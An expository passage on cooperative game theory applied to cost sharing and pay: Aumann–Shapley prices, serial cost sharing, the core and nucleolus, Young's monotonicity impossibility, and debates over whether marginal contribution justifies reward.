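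Equal treatment of interchangeable inputs is too weak a form of symmetry for this theorem. Suppose a plant burns the same kind of fuel from two tanks, holding 1 tonne and 2 tonnes, and its output is the cube of the total tonnage, or 27. The Shapley value, with each tank treated as a whole unit, distributes all the output, treats interchangeable tanks equally and is strongly monotonic. But it credits the small tank with 10 and the large one with 17, or 10 and 8.5 per tonne, although the fuel is identical. The Aumann–Shapley price is 9 per tonne for both.

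Mirman, Tauman and Zang show that relabelling one product can even change the charge for another. In their factory example, calculating the Shapley value by product gives a charge of 5.50 dollars per unit of product A. If the accountants list 10 of the 200 units of product B as a separate product, A's charge falls to 4.75 dollars per unit.

A form of symmetry strong enough for the theorem also covers changes of units and regrouping. Think of each input as a bundle of ingredients, and let $A_{ki}\ge0$ be the amount of ingredient $k$ in a unit of input $i$. If output depends only on the ingredients, so that $f(x)=g(Ax)$, then the price of each bundle must equal the total price of its contents:

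$$p_i(f,x)=\sum_k A_{ki}\,p_k(g,Ax).$$

Under this condition, known as aggregation invariance, fuel from either tank has the same price, a tonne costs a thousand times as much as a kilogram, and an input that contains nothing useful has a price of zero.

We can sketch the theorem with a construction from Samet and Tauman's *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982).

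1. Suppose output is the sum of two parts, $g(x)+h(x)$. Imagine two separate plants with their own supplies of every input. One produces $g$ and the other $h$.
2. The marginal products in the $g$ plant don't depend on $h$. By marginality, which strong monotonicity implies, its inputs keep the same prices if $h$ is replaced by zero. The other plant's inputs are then useless and can be ignored, so these are the prices for $g$ alone. The same argument applies to the $h$ plant.
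3. In the real firm, each unit of input works in both parts, so it is a bundle of one unit from each plant. Its price is therefore the sum of its price for $g$ and its price for $h$. The method must be additive, although nobody assumed this.
4. With a single input, full distribution makes the price equal to average output. By regrouping, this also fixes the prices for any function of a weighted sum of inputs, such as $(x+y)^2$.
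5. Every polynomial without a constant term is a combination of powers of such sums. Other smooth functions can be approximated by polynomials, and monotonicity ensures that a small change in marginal products has only a small effect on prices.

The print shop shows steps 3 and 4 at work. Its output is

$$xy=\tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\right].$$

With 5 presses and 8 hours, the average output of $(x+y)^2$ is 13 per unit of input, and the average output of $x^2$ is 5 per press. The term $y^2$ does not depend on the number of presses. The price of a press is therefore (13 − 5)/2 = 4, as before.

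### The route through additivity

Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, had already used additivity to derive the same prices in 1982 for a firm that shares its costs among products. They also assumed full distribution, independence from units of measurement, equal prices for products that play the same role in the cost function, and positivity. Positivity means that no price is negative if making more always costs more.

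Samet and Tauman dropped full distribution to see what each assumption contributes. The remaining four conditions allow any weighted average of marginal costs along the straight path, as long as no weight is negative. Putting all the weight at the end of the path gives marginal cost pricing. Spreading it evenly gives Aumann–Shapley prices, and only this choice satisfies full distribution, covering costs exactly for every cost function.

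Young replaces additivity and positivity with a single condition about incentives, which a company may find easier to defend to its managers. The prices still satisfy additivity and positivity, so they also suit accountants who value additivity.

### Telephone bills at Cornell

Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) applied the method to a practical problem before anybody had published these axioms. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, they considered an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the cost from many small users. They wanted rates that were fair and covered all costs. No single user affects the total much, so a theory of infinitely small pieces suits the problem. According to Samet and Tauman, Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone billing.

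Suppose a university pays 10 dollars an hour for its first 100 hours of calls and 4 dollars an hour after that. Its 200 hours of calls cost 1,400 dollars. Charging every caller the marginal cost of 4 dollars an hour would leave 600 dollars unpaid. The Aumann–Shapley price is 7 dollars an hour, because no caller has a better claim than any other to the lower rate.

Prices can also differ by time of day, and the straight path can then make them change abruptly. Suppose the university rents lines at 20 dollars each and needs enough for its busiest period. With 100 simultaneous calls at midday and 80 in the evening, it pays 2,000 dollars. Midday is the busier period all along the path, so midday callers pay everything. If evening calls increase to 101, the bill rises to 2,020 dollars and evening callers pay all of it. If both periods have 100 calls, marginal cost jumps at every point on the path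 and the formula gives no answer. A Shapley value that treats each period as one unit would change smoothly. As evening calls rose from 80 to 101, the midday charge would fall from 1,200 to 1,000 dollars and the evening charge would rise from 800 to 1,020. But this method has the same defect as in the example of the two fuel tanks.

Cornell's decision is evidence that the prices are practical to compute and that at least one institution found them acceptable. We can't infer from it whether callers used the telephone more sensibly as a result. The same kind of calculation works for other large cost problems. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) applied it to freight in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*.

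### Fixed costs

If a firm must pay a fixed cost $C$ before it makes anything, its cost function starts at $C$ instead of zero, and the integral recovers only the variable cost. No rule based on marginal costs alone can recover the total cost for every $C$, since an increase in $C$ leaves every marginal cost unchanged.

Mirman, Samet and Tauman (1983), in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices*, show that the usual axioms contradict each other when there is a fixed cost. Suppose a firm makes one red car and one blue car at a total cost of $x_1+x_2+C$, where $C$ is the fixed cost. The cars play the same role, so they should have the same price. But the accountants could split the cost into $x_1$ and $x_2+C$. Under additivity, the red car's price would then be 1 and the blue car's would be $1+C$.

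They weaken additivity and divide the fixed cost in proportion to the Aumann–Shapley prices for the variable cost. This brings back the distortion of scaling. If the fixed cost $C$ is 10 and each car's variable cost is 1, each car is charged 6. If the blue car's variable cost then rises to 3, the total is 14. The blue car's charge rises to 10.50 and the red car's falls to 3.50, so the red car's manager gains 2.50 from a colleague's higher costs.

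Sometimes a firm can avoid the problem by looking at the long run, when it can choose its technology. In an example from Mirman and colleagues, a firm makes 6 units of each of two products. One technology has no fixed cost and variable costs of 3 and 2 per unit. The other has a fixed cost of 9 and variable costs of 1 per unit for both products. The second is cheaper at full scale, with a total cost of 21, but the first is cheaper below half scale. The path therefore uses each technology for half its length, which gives prices of 2 and 1.50. Variable costs account for 1 of each price, and the remaining 1 and 0.50 recover the fixed cost of 9. This works only if the firm could do without the fixed cost at a small scale.

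### Amounts that come in whole units

Machines and employees cannot be divided into arbitrarily small amounts. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) describes the natural adaptation of the method to such inputs, which treats each whole unit of each good as a separate player and computes the Shapley value.

The continuous formula and the whole-unit count can give noticeably different shares in small groups. Suppose a machine's output is the square of the number of workers who run it. With two workers, output is 4. The continuous formula gives the workers 2.67 in total and the machine 1.33, while counting whole units gives the workers 2.33 and the machine 1.67. With twenty workers, the approximation is close, since the machine's share is 33.3% by the continuous formula and 34.2% by whole units.

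### Incentives to change quantities

Young's theorem compares technologies with input quantities held fixed, so it does not imply that a supplier who delivers more will earn more. Suppose $x$ tonnes of fibre and $y$ tonnes of resin make panels worth $400xy/(x+y)$ dollars. With one tonne of each, the panels are worth 200 dollars and each supplier gets 100. If the fibre supplier delivers 3 tonnes instead, the value rises to 300 dollars, but fibre's share falls to 75. Because returns to scale are constant, the Aumann–Shapley price per tonne of each input equals its marginal product. A fibre supplier who foresees the lower payment will hold back two tonnes, as a monopolist would.

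Even when a supplier gains by supplying more, the gain may be less than the output added. If one person supplies all the labour in the weaving shed and adds an eleventh weaver, output rises by about 5.9 metres. The weavers' share is half of output, so the supplier receives only about 2.9 metres of the increase.

### Other paths, and serial cost sharing

Payments also add up along paths other than the straight one. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) describes a class of incremental methods, each of which sums marginal costs along some path from zero to the actual quantities. With output $x+xy$ and one day of each input, bringing in all the labour first gives labour and the machine 1 each. Bringing in the machine first gives labour 2 and the machine 0. The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas objected in the 1970s that the facts of production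 give no basis for choosing one path over another. Mirman, Tauman and Zang answer that the axioms provide that basis. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts the axioms, but it does not show how the firm actually grew.

Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker proposed serial cost sharing, which uses a different path. All quantities grow at the same rate until the smallest reaches its final level, and then the others continue without it. In the panel example, fibre and resin each earn 100 dollars from the first tonne. The fibre supplier also keeps the entire 100 dollars that its other two tonnes add, for a total of 200, so it has no reason to withhold them.

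This path depends on the units of measurement, which is a weakness. If we count fibre in half-tonnes, the paths of the two inputs separate sooner and resin's share falls from 100 dollars to 44. Serial sharing therefore makes most sense when everyone wants the same thing, such as hours on a shared computer.

Suppose two divisions use such a computer, and a total of $q$ hours costs $q^2$ dollars. One uses 1 hour and the other 3, so the cost is 16 dollars. The Aumann–Shapley price here equals the average cost of 4 dollars an hour, so the bills are 4 and 12 dollars. Under serial sharing, the small user pays half the cost of 2 hours, or 2 dollars, and the large user pays 14. If the large user increases its use to 5 hours, the small user's bill rises to 6 dollars under Aumann–Shapley pricing but stays at 2 under serial sharing.

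The sharing rule affects how much the divisions choose to use. Suppose each of the two divisions values an hour at 12 dollars and chooses its own quantity. The best total is 6 hours, with a net benefit of 36 dollars. Under average cost pricing, each division chooses 4 hours because the other pays part of the extra cost, and the net benefit is 32 dollars. Under serial sharing, each chooses 3 hours, which gives the best total.

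Serial sharing loses this advantage if the divisions value the computer differently. If one values an hour at only 6 dollars, it should use none. Under average cost pricing it does use none, the other division uses 6 hours, and the net benefit is 36 dollars. Under serial sharing, the protection given to the lower-value division leads it to use 1.5 hours, and the net benefit falls to 27 dollars.

In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Eric Friedman and Moulin considered methods that are additive and charge nothing for a good that never affects costs. They proved that no such method has all the desirable properties.

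| Method | Conditions that single it out |
|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley prices | Independence from units of measurement, and average cost pricing when goods are interchangeable |
| Serial cost sharing | Nobody pays less by demanding more, and a cap on each bill when goods are interchangeable |
| Averages over orders in which each person's whole demand joins at once | Independence from units of measurement, and nobody pays less by demanding more |

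No other combination of these four conditions is possible. A company that wants average cost pricing for interchangeable goods must therefore accept that, for some cost functions, a division could cut its bill by asking for more.

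## When a group would do better on its own

The Shapley value divides the total exactly, but some participants may still do better without the rest. With the modified figures for the Tennessee dam, it assigns navigation and power a combined cost of 380,104.83 thousand dollars, but a dam for those two purposes alone would cost 378,821 thousand. They would save about 1.28 million dollars by leaving flood control out.

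### Two tests and the core

In his study of the TVA, Ransmeier argued that no purpose or combination of purposes should pay more than it would cost to serve them separately. Economists now call this the stand-alone test. If $x_i$ is unit $i$'s bill, it requires, for every coalition $S$,

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\le c(S).$$

The incremental test sets a minimum instead. Every coalition must pay at least what it adds to the cost of serving everyone else:

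$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge c(N)-c(N\setminus S).$$

If the bills sum to the total cost, the two tests are equivalent, because the others must pay whatever a coalition doesn't. A coalition therefore pays less than the cost it adds exactly when the others together pay more than their stand-alone cost. Flood control's Shapley bill is 134,895.17, which is 1,283.83 less than the 136,179 it adds to the project's cost, so navigation and power together pay 1,283.83 more than their stand-alone cost.

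Young and colleagues point out that the tests are justified for different reasons. The stand-alone test gives people a reason to stay, while the incremental test prevents some users from subsidising others, which may matter even if nobody is free to leave.

The core is the set of divisions that pass these tests for every coalition. When the units share output, each coalition must receive at least its worth. Ann can make 10 alone and Ben nothing, so any division of their 20 that gives Ann between 10 and 20 is in the core. Her Shapley value of 15 is in the middle of that range.

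Sometimes the core contains only one division. *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility* (2026) gives an example with three customers. Suppose a service visit costs 60 dollars and can serve everyone available at that time. The second customer's hours overlap with the first's and with the third's, but the first and third have no time in common, so the company makes two visits for 120 dollars. The only core division charges the customers 60, 0 and 60 dollars. The first and third customers each need a visit anyway, so each would accept any contribution from the second, and this competition drives her bill to zero. The Shapley value charges 50, 20 and 50 dollars, so the first two customers together pay 70 dollars, although they could share a visit for 60.

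The core can also be empty. Young and colleagues describe seven identical users who save 63 together, while any five could save 48. No matter how the seven divide their savings, some five of them receive at most 45.

### Why no rule can do both

Young calls a cost-sharing rule monotonic if, when one coalition's cost rises and all other costs stay the same, no member of that coalition pays less. This condition is weaker than strong monotonicity, but Young proved in 1985 that with five or more units, no monotonic rule always gives a division in the core when the core is not empty.

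His proof uses an example with five units.

| Units served | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Before the change, any group not in the table costs as much as the cheapest group in the table that includes it. The change raises the cost to 12 for every group that includes units 1, 4 and 5, and leaves all other costs the same.

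Each unit belongs to exactly three of the first five groups in the table, so adding up those groups' payments counts every bill three times. The payments therefore total 33, three times the full cost of 11. Before the change, the groups' stand-alone limits also total 33, so each group must pay exactly its limit. Unit 3 pays 11 − 9 = 2, unit 5 pays 3 − 2 = 1, and solving for the rest gives bills of (0, 1, 2, 7, 1). After the change, the limits total 36, again three times the full cost, and the only core division is (3, 0, 0, 6, 3).

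Any rule that stays in the core must cut unit 4's bill from 7 to 6, even though unit 4 belongs to every group whose cost rose. It must also cut unit 2's bill from 1 to 0, although marginality would keep that bill the same because unit 2 adds as much to the cost of every group as before. The Shapley value would raise the bills of units 1, 4 and 5 by 0.50 each and leave unit 2's unchanged. It would lower unit 3's bill by 0.50, because unit 3 now adds less to the cost of serving the others.

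Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the impossibility to four units and found infinitely many monotonic core rules for three. *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, by Izquierdo and Rafels, gives a short proof for four units. Suppose two builders each make 30 with their usual finisher and 20 with the other, so the four workers make 60 in total.

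1. Suppose both builders and the first finisher learn to make 60 without the second finisher. The second finisher now adds nothing, and so gets nothing in the core.
2. The second builder could make 30 with the second finisher, so he must get at least 30. The first builder could make 20 with that finisher, so he must get at least 20.
3. At most 10 is left for the first finisher. Under a monotonic rule, this finisher cannot have received more than 10 before the improvement.
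4. The same argument for each of the other groups of three limits every worker to 10 in the original situation. Together they would receive at most 40 of the 60 they make.

The original core contains many divisions here, so the conflict can arise even when the core is larger than a single point. Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist Michael Maschler's advice that anyone who considers monotonicity essential should sometimes discard the core.

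### The nucleolus and the Swedish overrun

The best-known rule for choosing one division from the core is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. A coalition's saving is its stand-alone cost minus what it pays. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. On the modified dam, flood control saves 2,323.50 thousand dollars, navigation and power together save the same amount, and no other division gives both a larger saving.

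Young's argument for the nucleolus is that it is consistent. Once everyone accepts flood control's bill, applying the nucleolus to the remaining cost, counting the options navigation and power still have, gives those two the same bills as before. The same is true of any subgroup, so the rule gives no subgroup a reason to reopen the settlement.

The nucleolus can still reward someone when costs rise. Young and colleagues also applied it to a 4 million crown overrun on the Swedish water project, assuming that the cost of every smaller system stayed the same. The table compares the nucleolus with a variant, the proportional nucleolus, and names each group of municipalities after one or two of its towns.

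| Millions of crowns | Nucleolus before | Nucleolus after | Change | Change under the proportional nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | 20.35 | 20.76 | +0.41 | +0.25 |
| Helsingborg | 12.06 | 13.25 | +1.19 | +0.74 |
| Kävlinge and Lomma | 5.00 | 4.51 | −0.49 | +1.20 |
| Lund | 8.61 | 9.80 | +1.19 | +1.17 |
| Malmö | 18.32 | 19.16 | +0.84 | +0.32 |
| Trelleborg | 19.49 | 20.33 | +0.84 | +0.32 |

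Kävlinge and Lomma pay 0.49 million less, a larger rebate than under the separable costs–remaining benefits method.

The need to stay in the core cannot explain this rebate, because the overrun leaves the core empty. The incremental test would require at least 38.87 million from Malmö and Trelleborg together and 50.43 million from the other four groups. The total, 89.30 million, is more than the project's cost of 87.82 million.

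The proportional nucleolus avoids the problem by measuring each coalition's position as a percentage of what that coalition could save by itself. It also selects a core allocation whenever one exists, but an overrun reduces everybody's savings by the same percentage, here 16%. More generally, *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that a rule can stay in the core, treat identical units alike and never lower anyone's bill when only the total cost rises. Young's theorem applies when the costs of smaller coalitions can change too.

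This suggests a compromise for a single construction project. Young and colleagues note that participants usually have to abandon their alternatives once they sign an agreement. The participants could fix the estimates for those alternatives when they sign, then use the proportional nucleolus to divide the project's actual cost. But they would still have a reason to distort the estimates before signing.

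### When contributions grow with the group

The Shapley value can fall outside the core, but Shapley proved in 1971 that it lies in the core of every convex game. In a convex game, a player's contribution never shrinks as the group it joins grows. When costs are shared, the corresponding condition is that a unit never adds more to the cost of a larger group than to the cost of a smaller group within it.

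*Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) gives a short proof. The units join in any order, and each is paid what it adds. If the members of a coalition $S$ joined in the same order without the outsiders, each would join the same group or a smaller one, and so would add no more than it actually did. The members' actual payments therefore total at least $v(S)$. Since this holds for every order, it also holds for the average of the payments over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

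Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, had already shown that in such games the value is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points, so it lies centrally within the core.

These are also games where last-unit contributions tend to exceed total output. In the workshop whose output is the square of its number of workers, three workers' last-unit contributions total 15 on an output of 9, but the Shapley value gives each worker 3. No worker or pair can gain by leaving, since one worker alone makes 1 and a pair makes 4. Averaging marginal contributions therefore solves the over-claiming problem here without giving anyone a reason to leave. In the square-root workshop, three workers make 1.73 together but each could make 1 alone, so the core is empty and no sharing rule could keep them together voluntarily.

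Birmingham airport's runway costs meet Shapley's condition, because adding an aircraft to a larger group never raises the cost of the runway by more than adding it to a smaller one. So no group of aircraft could build its own runway for less than its total Shapley fees. The TVA's original cost estimates also meet the condition. If we raise only the cost of the full dam, the condition holds up to about 496.1 million dollars, and the Shapley value stays in the core up to about 513.1 million. Above about 519.6 million, the core is empty, because a dam for navigation and power plus a separate flood control project would be cheaper than the full dam. Young's modified figure of 515 million is between the last two thresholds, so the core is not empty but the Shapley value is outside it.

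The Shapley value can fall far outside the core when a game isn't convex. In an example from *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (2026), two partners and a third person make 1 together, but coordination costs leave the partners with −3 if they work without him. The Shapley value gives the third person 4/3 and each partner −1/6, though either partner could get 0 alone. This result assumes that the partners can't avoid the loss. If they could decline to work together, their worth as a pair would be 0 and each of the three people would get 1/3, which is in the core.

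Even in a convex game, the timing of payments matters. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, studies what happens if people receive their marginal contributions as they join. In the square workshop, the first worker would get 1, the second 3 and the third 5, so anyone invited to join first would rather wait. Lim shows that payments to existing members can remove this incentive. For example, the second worker could keep 2 of the 3 he adds and give 1 to the first, and the third could keep 3 of the 5 he adds and give 1 to each of the others. Everyone then ends up with 3, whatever the order.

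### Choosing between the core and marginality

If the Shapley value is in the core, participants can use it without giving any group a reason to leave. If it isn't, the choice of how to share the output depends on whether any group can really leave and how often the figures will change.

The core matters most when participants are negotiating a single agreement and have practical alternatives. Young gives the example of a regulated monopoly whose revenue from some of its products exceeds the cost of supplying them separately. A competitor could profitably take over those products, leaving the monopoly to supply the others at a loss. For one-off problems like this, Young prefers a core rule and considers the nucleolus a strong candidate.

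Head office can usually stop a company's divisions from leaving, but the divisions' managers influence the costs it allocates every year. Monotonicity is then more valuable than protection against departures. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young recommends the Shapley value when the underlying situation keeps changing. Basteck and Huettner report that Martin Shubik, who first applied game theory to cost accounting, considered monotonicity essential to prevent "corporate idiocy". They also note that under the nucleolus a coalition cannot gain as a group when only its own worth falls, though one member may still gain at the others' expense. If a company lets its divisions buy services from outside suppliers, they can credibly threaten to leave, so it has to consider the core as well.

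Neither kind of rule prevents every manipulation. Suppose the first and third customers in the service-visit example hide some of their free time, so that only the third still overlaps with the second. The company still makes two visits. Under the nucleolus, the first customer's bill stays at 60 dollars while the third's falls from 60 to 30. Under the Shapley value, the first customer's bill rises from 50 to 60 dollars and the third's falls from 50 to 30. Together they would save 10 dollars, though the first customer would want compensation from the third.

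The size of the possible gain from leaving matters too. Under the Shapley value, the Helsingborg, Lund and Kävlinge groups in Sweden would together pay 0.43 million crowns more than their own system would cost, or about 1.6% of their combined bill. On the modified dam, navigation and power overpay by only 1.28 million dollars, about a third of 1%. They would have no financial reason to leave if a separate project required more than that in extra legal and planning costs.

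## Whether marginal contribution is a fair basis for reward

The Shapley value gives Ben 5 of the 20 that he and Ann make each day. He can't do better alone, and his share doesn't change when Ann gets faster. But Ann could not make 20 without him, and he may ask why she should get three times as much. Economists and philosophers have several answers, based on different ideas of fairness.

### Clark's claim and Young's

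John Bates Clark held that competition gives each factor of production what it creates, and that this makes the result just. *A Linguistic Analysis of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution* (Pullen, 2001) explains how Clark identified what a factor creates. When one labourer is added to a farm and the land and equipment stay the same, Clark attributes all the extra output to that labourer. If people have a right to own what they make, as John Locke argued, the labourer has a moral claim to the extra output.

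Milton Friedman later stated a similar principle: "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces" (quoted in Ellerman 2025, *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*). Under this principle, the owner of a loom has a claim to whatever the loom adds, even if somebody else does all the weaving.

Young claimed much less than Clark. His marginality principle doesn't depend on a competitive market or on the idea that a contribution is an object somebody has made. This makes it easier to defend than Clark's claim, but it also means that the principle alone can't justify giving Ann more than Ben.

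### Desert, incentives and impartiality

One reason to pay Ann more is that she deserves it. Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* presents the strongest form of this argument before attacking it. On this argument, people should get out of an enterprise roughly what they put into it. An economy exists to benefit the people in it, so a worker's contribution is the benefit she provides to others. The market value of her marginal product measures that benefit, at least roughly. The measure is rough partly because it depends on buyers' wealth. A tutor with rich pupils can have a higher marginal product than an equally helpful tutor with poor ones.

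An argument from incentives is different because it justifies pay by its future effects. It gives no reason to pay Ann more if she would work just as fast for less money. But if Ben will take a course only if his pay rises by 6, that is a reason to raise it, whether or not he deserves the money.

Impartiality requires that shares not depend on who somebody is. If Ann and Ben exchanged all their abilities, they should exchange their shares too. Equal division also passes this test, so impartiality rules out favouritism but doesn't establish that shares should depend on contribution.

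Desert does not directly imply the marginality principle either. Behrle distinguishes non-comparative desert, where Ann deserves a certain amount whatever Ben gets, from comparative desert, where she deserves, say, twice what Ben gets. Marginality resembles non-comparative desert, since it keeps Ann's share fixed as long as her contributions are the same. Dividing output in proportion to last-unit contributions resembles comparative desert.

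Behrle thinks non-comparative desert is implausible when each person's contribution depends on other people's work. A defender of the marginality principle can reply that it already allows for much of this dependence, because Ann's share may rise when Ben gets better at finishing her furniture.

### What a worker makes and what a worker adds

Pullen objects that an extra labourer does not make the extra output alone. The land and equipment help to produce it even though their quantities stay the same. Suppose a man can dig 10 metres of ditch a day with his hands and 200 with a spade. Adding the spade raises output by 190 metres, so we might credit it with 95% of the ditch. The same method credits the man with all 200 metres if we start with the spade and add him second, because a spade digs nothing by itself.

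The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns 105 metres to the man and 95 to the spade. These shares add up to the total output, but they do not show which metres the man dug, because no such fact exists. Behrle makes a similar point about a worker whose marginal product is one chair. The worker need not have built any particular chair, but the figure is still meaningful because output would be one chair lower without the worker. Pullen's objection therefore defeats Clark's claim about what each factor creates, but not a claim about how much difference each makes to output.

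Pullen also argues that marginal productivity theory rewards the wrong person. One man cannot move a log, but two men can roll it 20 metres and earn 10 dollars. If the second man adds all 20 metres, he should apparently get the whole 10 dollars. But either man could be counted as the second, and the log stops if either leaves, so each has a last-unit contribution of 10 dollars. This is the adding-up problem again, because the contributions total 20 dollars and the men earn only 10. The Shapley value gives them 5 dollars each.

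He also warns that an employer who pays labour its whole marginal product will have nothing left for capital. This is true of the weaving shed, which has increasing returns, but not of the farmer's field, where paying every labourer what the last one added still left a rent for the landowner.

Ellerman's main objection is that only people can be responsible for a product, even though tools such as wrenches help to cause it. He cites Friedrich von Wieser, who observed in 1889 that a judge holds the murderer responsible for the whole crime, although the murderer could not have committed it without a weapon. Economists who divide a product between labour and machines treat both as if they could earn something.

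Ellerman adds that the usual picture of factors sharing the product is legally false. The employer owns all the output and owes the cost of all the inputs. Employees receive their wages even if an accident destroys everything they made. Which party is the employer depends on who hires whom. In the 1950s, for example, the car maker Packard leased a Detroit factory from its owner, Chrysler, and ran production there itself. Ellerman concludes that the people who work in an enterprise should jointly own its output and owe its costs.

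Suppose we accept all of this and make Ann and Ben joint owners of the workshop. They still have to divide the 20 between them, and they can ask whether each person's share should depend on that person's contributions. Ellerman's argument concerns who should be in the group that divides the product. It counts against Friedman's principle, under which the owner of a tool gets what the tool adds, but much less against Young's. When a dam's cost is divided among its purposes, nobody thinks that flood control deserves a low share of the cost, so the case for applying marginality there has to rest on incentives and impartiality.

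### Contributions that depend on other people

Behrle accepts that workers make measurable differences to output, but argues that the size of the difference is mostly not about the worker. This matters because people can deserve something on the basis of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about them.

In Behrle's main example, a hundred workers build a magic mud-and-thatch house that multiplies any wheat placed inside it by a hundred. Each worker brings some building material, but the others could have managed without any one person's share. Ninety-nine of the workers then bring one bushel of wheat each, and the last brings ten. The house turns their 109 bushels into 10,900. Without the last worker they would have 1,000 bushels fewer, and without any one of the others, 100 fewer. The building work earns nothing, because the house would have been built without any one of them. Payment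 by last-unit contribution therefore gives the last worker ten times as much as anyone else, although all hundred did the same amount of building.

Behrle suggests that the builders as a group deserve roughly half the credit for each worker's contribution. If we share that half equally, the last worker gets about 555 bushels and each of the others about 105.

Interdependence does not always have this effect. Behrle borrows an example in which a green fertiliser makes a plant grow 2 inches, a blue one makes it grow 4, and the two together make it grow 14. Their last-unit contributions are 10 and 12 inches, which are proportionally much closer than their separate effects. Payment by last-unit contribution fails in the wheat example because the workers create the multiplying effect only as a large group.

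Behrle thinks complex economies resemble the wheat example. A television is worthless without electricity, transport, shops and programmes, so several separate groups could each reduce a television worker's marginal product to zero by stopping work. Other people's products depend on the television worker's labour too, but an individual's effect of this kind can be tiny even when the group's effect is enormous, as with road menders. Adding up individual effects therefore leaves most of the benefit unassigned, and Behrle sees no contribution-based objection to sharing the unassigned part equally.

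Scaling up the individual effects would not help. Suppose ninety-nine workers each account for 0.001% of a collective benefit and one accounts for 0.1%. These effects total less than 0.2%, but dividing the whole benefit in proportion to them would give about half of it to that one worker.

The best reply is that last-unit contributions are the wrong measure. The Shapley value also counts what people add to smaller groups, where one more builder may be essential. Suppose any fifty workers are enough to build the house. In each order of joining, the fiftieth worker completes it and gets credit for multiplying all the wheat brought so far. The last of Behrle's workers then has a Shapley value of about 563 bushels and each of the others about 104, almost the same as under Behrle's suggestion. If the house needs ninety-nine builders, the figures are about 127 and 109. So a rule that satisfies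 the marginality principle can reward collective work that last-unit contributions leave out.

Behrle considers a version of this reply and rejects it for whole economies. To apply the Shapley value, we would need to know what an investment bank's analyst would add as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. This makes no sense, because the job could not exist without a large economy around it. This is a strong objection to using the Shapley value to justify the general pattern of incomes, but it is weaker for a workshop or a dam project, where people can estimate what smaller groups would do. Behrle also limits the conclusion to desert, and says that interdependence does not straightforwardly undermine other arguments for unequal pay.

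### Unearned talent and unmet need

Rawls saw the appeal of rewarding people by contribution but doubted that contribution could settle what is just. People do not earn their natural talents, or the luck of living when others will pay for those talents. If Ann's skill comes from unusually steady hands, it may seem unfair that she gets 15 and Ben gets 5.

How serious this objection is depends on what follows from a talent being unearned. Behrle cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's distinction between two readings of Rawls. On the strong reading, unearned talents should never determine anybody's share. On the weaker reading, shares may follow talents if there is a separate justification, such as the benefit to other people. Critics of the strong reading, including Robert Nozick, argue that if we could deserve things only on the basis of what we already deserved, the chain would never end and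 nobody would deserve anything. David Miller and Thomas Mulligan, who defend reward by contribution, accept part of Rawls's concern and also require equality of opportunity. That requirement helps somebody who never had the chance to train, but it doesn't make up for a lack of natural talent, such as steady hands.

Paying by marginal contribution also ignores need. If Cleo joins the workshop after an injury and adds nothing to any coalition, she is a null player, and the Shapley value gives her nothing. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2017) shows that marginality leads to this result even without symmetry or full distribution, provided that nobody's pay is negative, total pay never exceeds output, and extra members never reduce output.

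Defenders can answer that people can have income other than pay. The workshop could put a quarter of its output into a fund for people in need and divide the remaining 15 by the Shapley value, giving Ann 11.25 and Ben 3.75. These shares still satisfy marginality, but Cleo's income from the fund would depend on what Ann and Ben produce. The principle is therefore defensible as a rule for pay if some other institution provides for people in need, but much harder to defend otherwise.

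### Which changes are irrelevant

Stovall uses a condition that sounds close to Young's. It requires that nobody's pay change if one worker's productivity at one task changes but the best assignment of workers to tasks still produces the same output. He proves that equal division is the only rule that meets this condition, distributes all the output, and pays workers with identical productivities equally.

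The car dealership example illustrates the proof. The stronger seller sells 5 cars on the busy shift or 3 on the slow one, and the weaker seller sells 2 on the busy shift or 1 on the slow one. Total sales are highest when the stronger seller works the busy shift and the weaker seller works the slow one, for 5 + 1 = 6 cars.

1. Reduce the two unused figures, the stronger seller's 3 and the weaker seller's 2, to zero. The best total is still 6, so nobody's pay changes.
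2. Raise the weaker seller's figure for the busy shift to 5, and then the stronger seller's figure for the slow shift to 1. The best total remains 6 after each change.
3. Both workers can now sell 5 or 1, so they must get equal pay, which is 3 each. They must therefore have received 3 each at the start.

Under Young's principle, step 2 changes the weaker seller's pay, because a seller who could sell 5 cars alone contributes more than one who could sell 2. The Shapley value gives the weaker seller 1.50 at the start and 3 at the end.

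Under Stovall's condition, a change is irrelevant to everybody if total output stays the same, while under Young's it is irrelevant to any worker whose own contributions stay the same, even if total output rises. When the stronger seller learns to sell one more car on either shift, the weaker seller's pay stays at 1.50 under the Shapley value but rises from 3 to 3.50 under equal division. The two conditions differ on whether unused ability should count. A seller assigned the slow shift for the good of the dealership may reasonably want credit for what she could have sold on the busy one.

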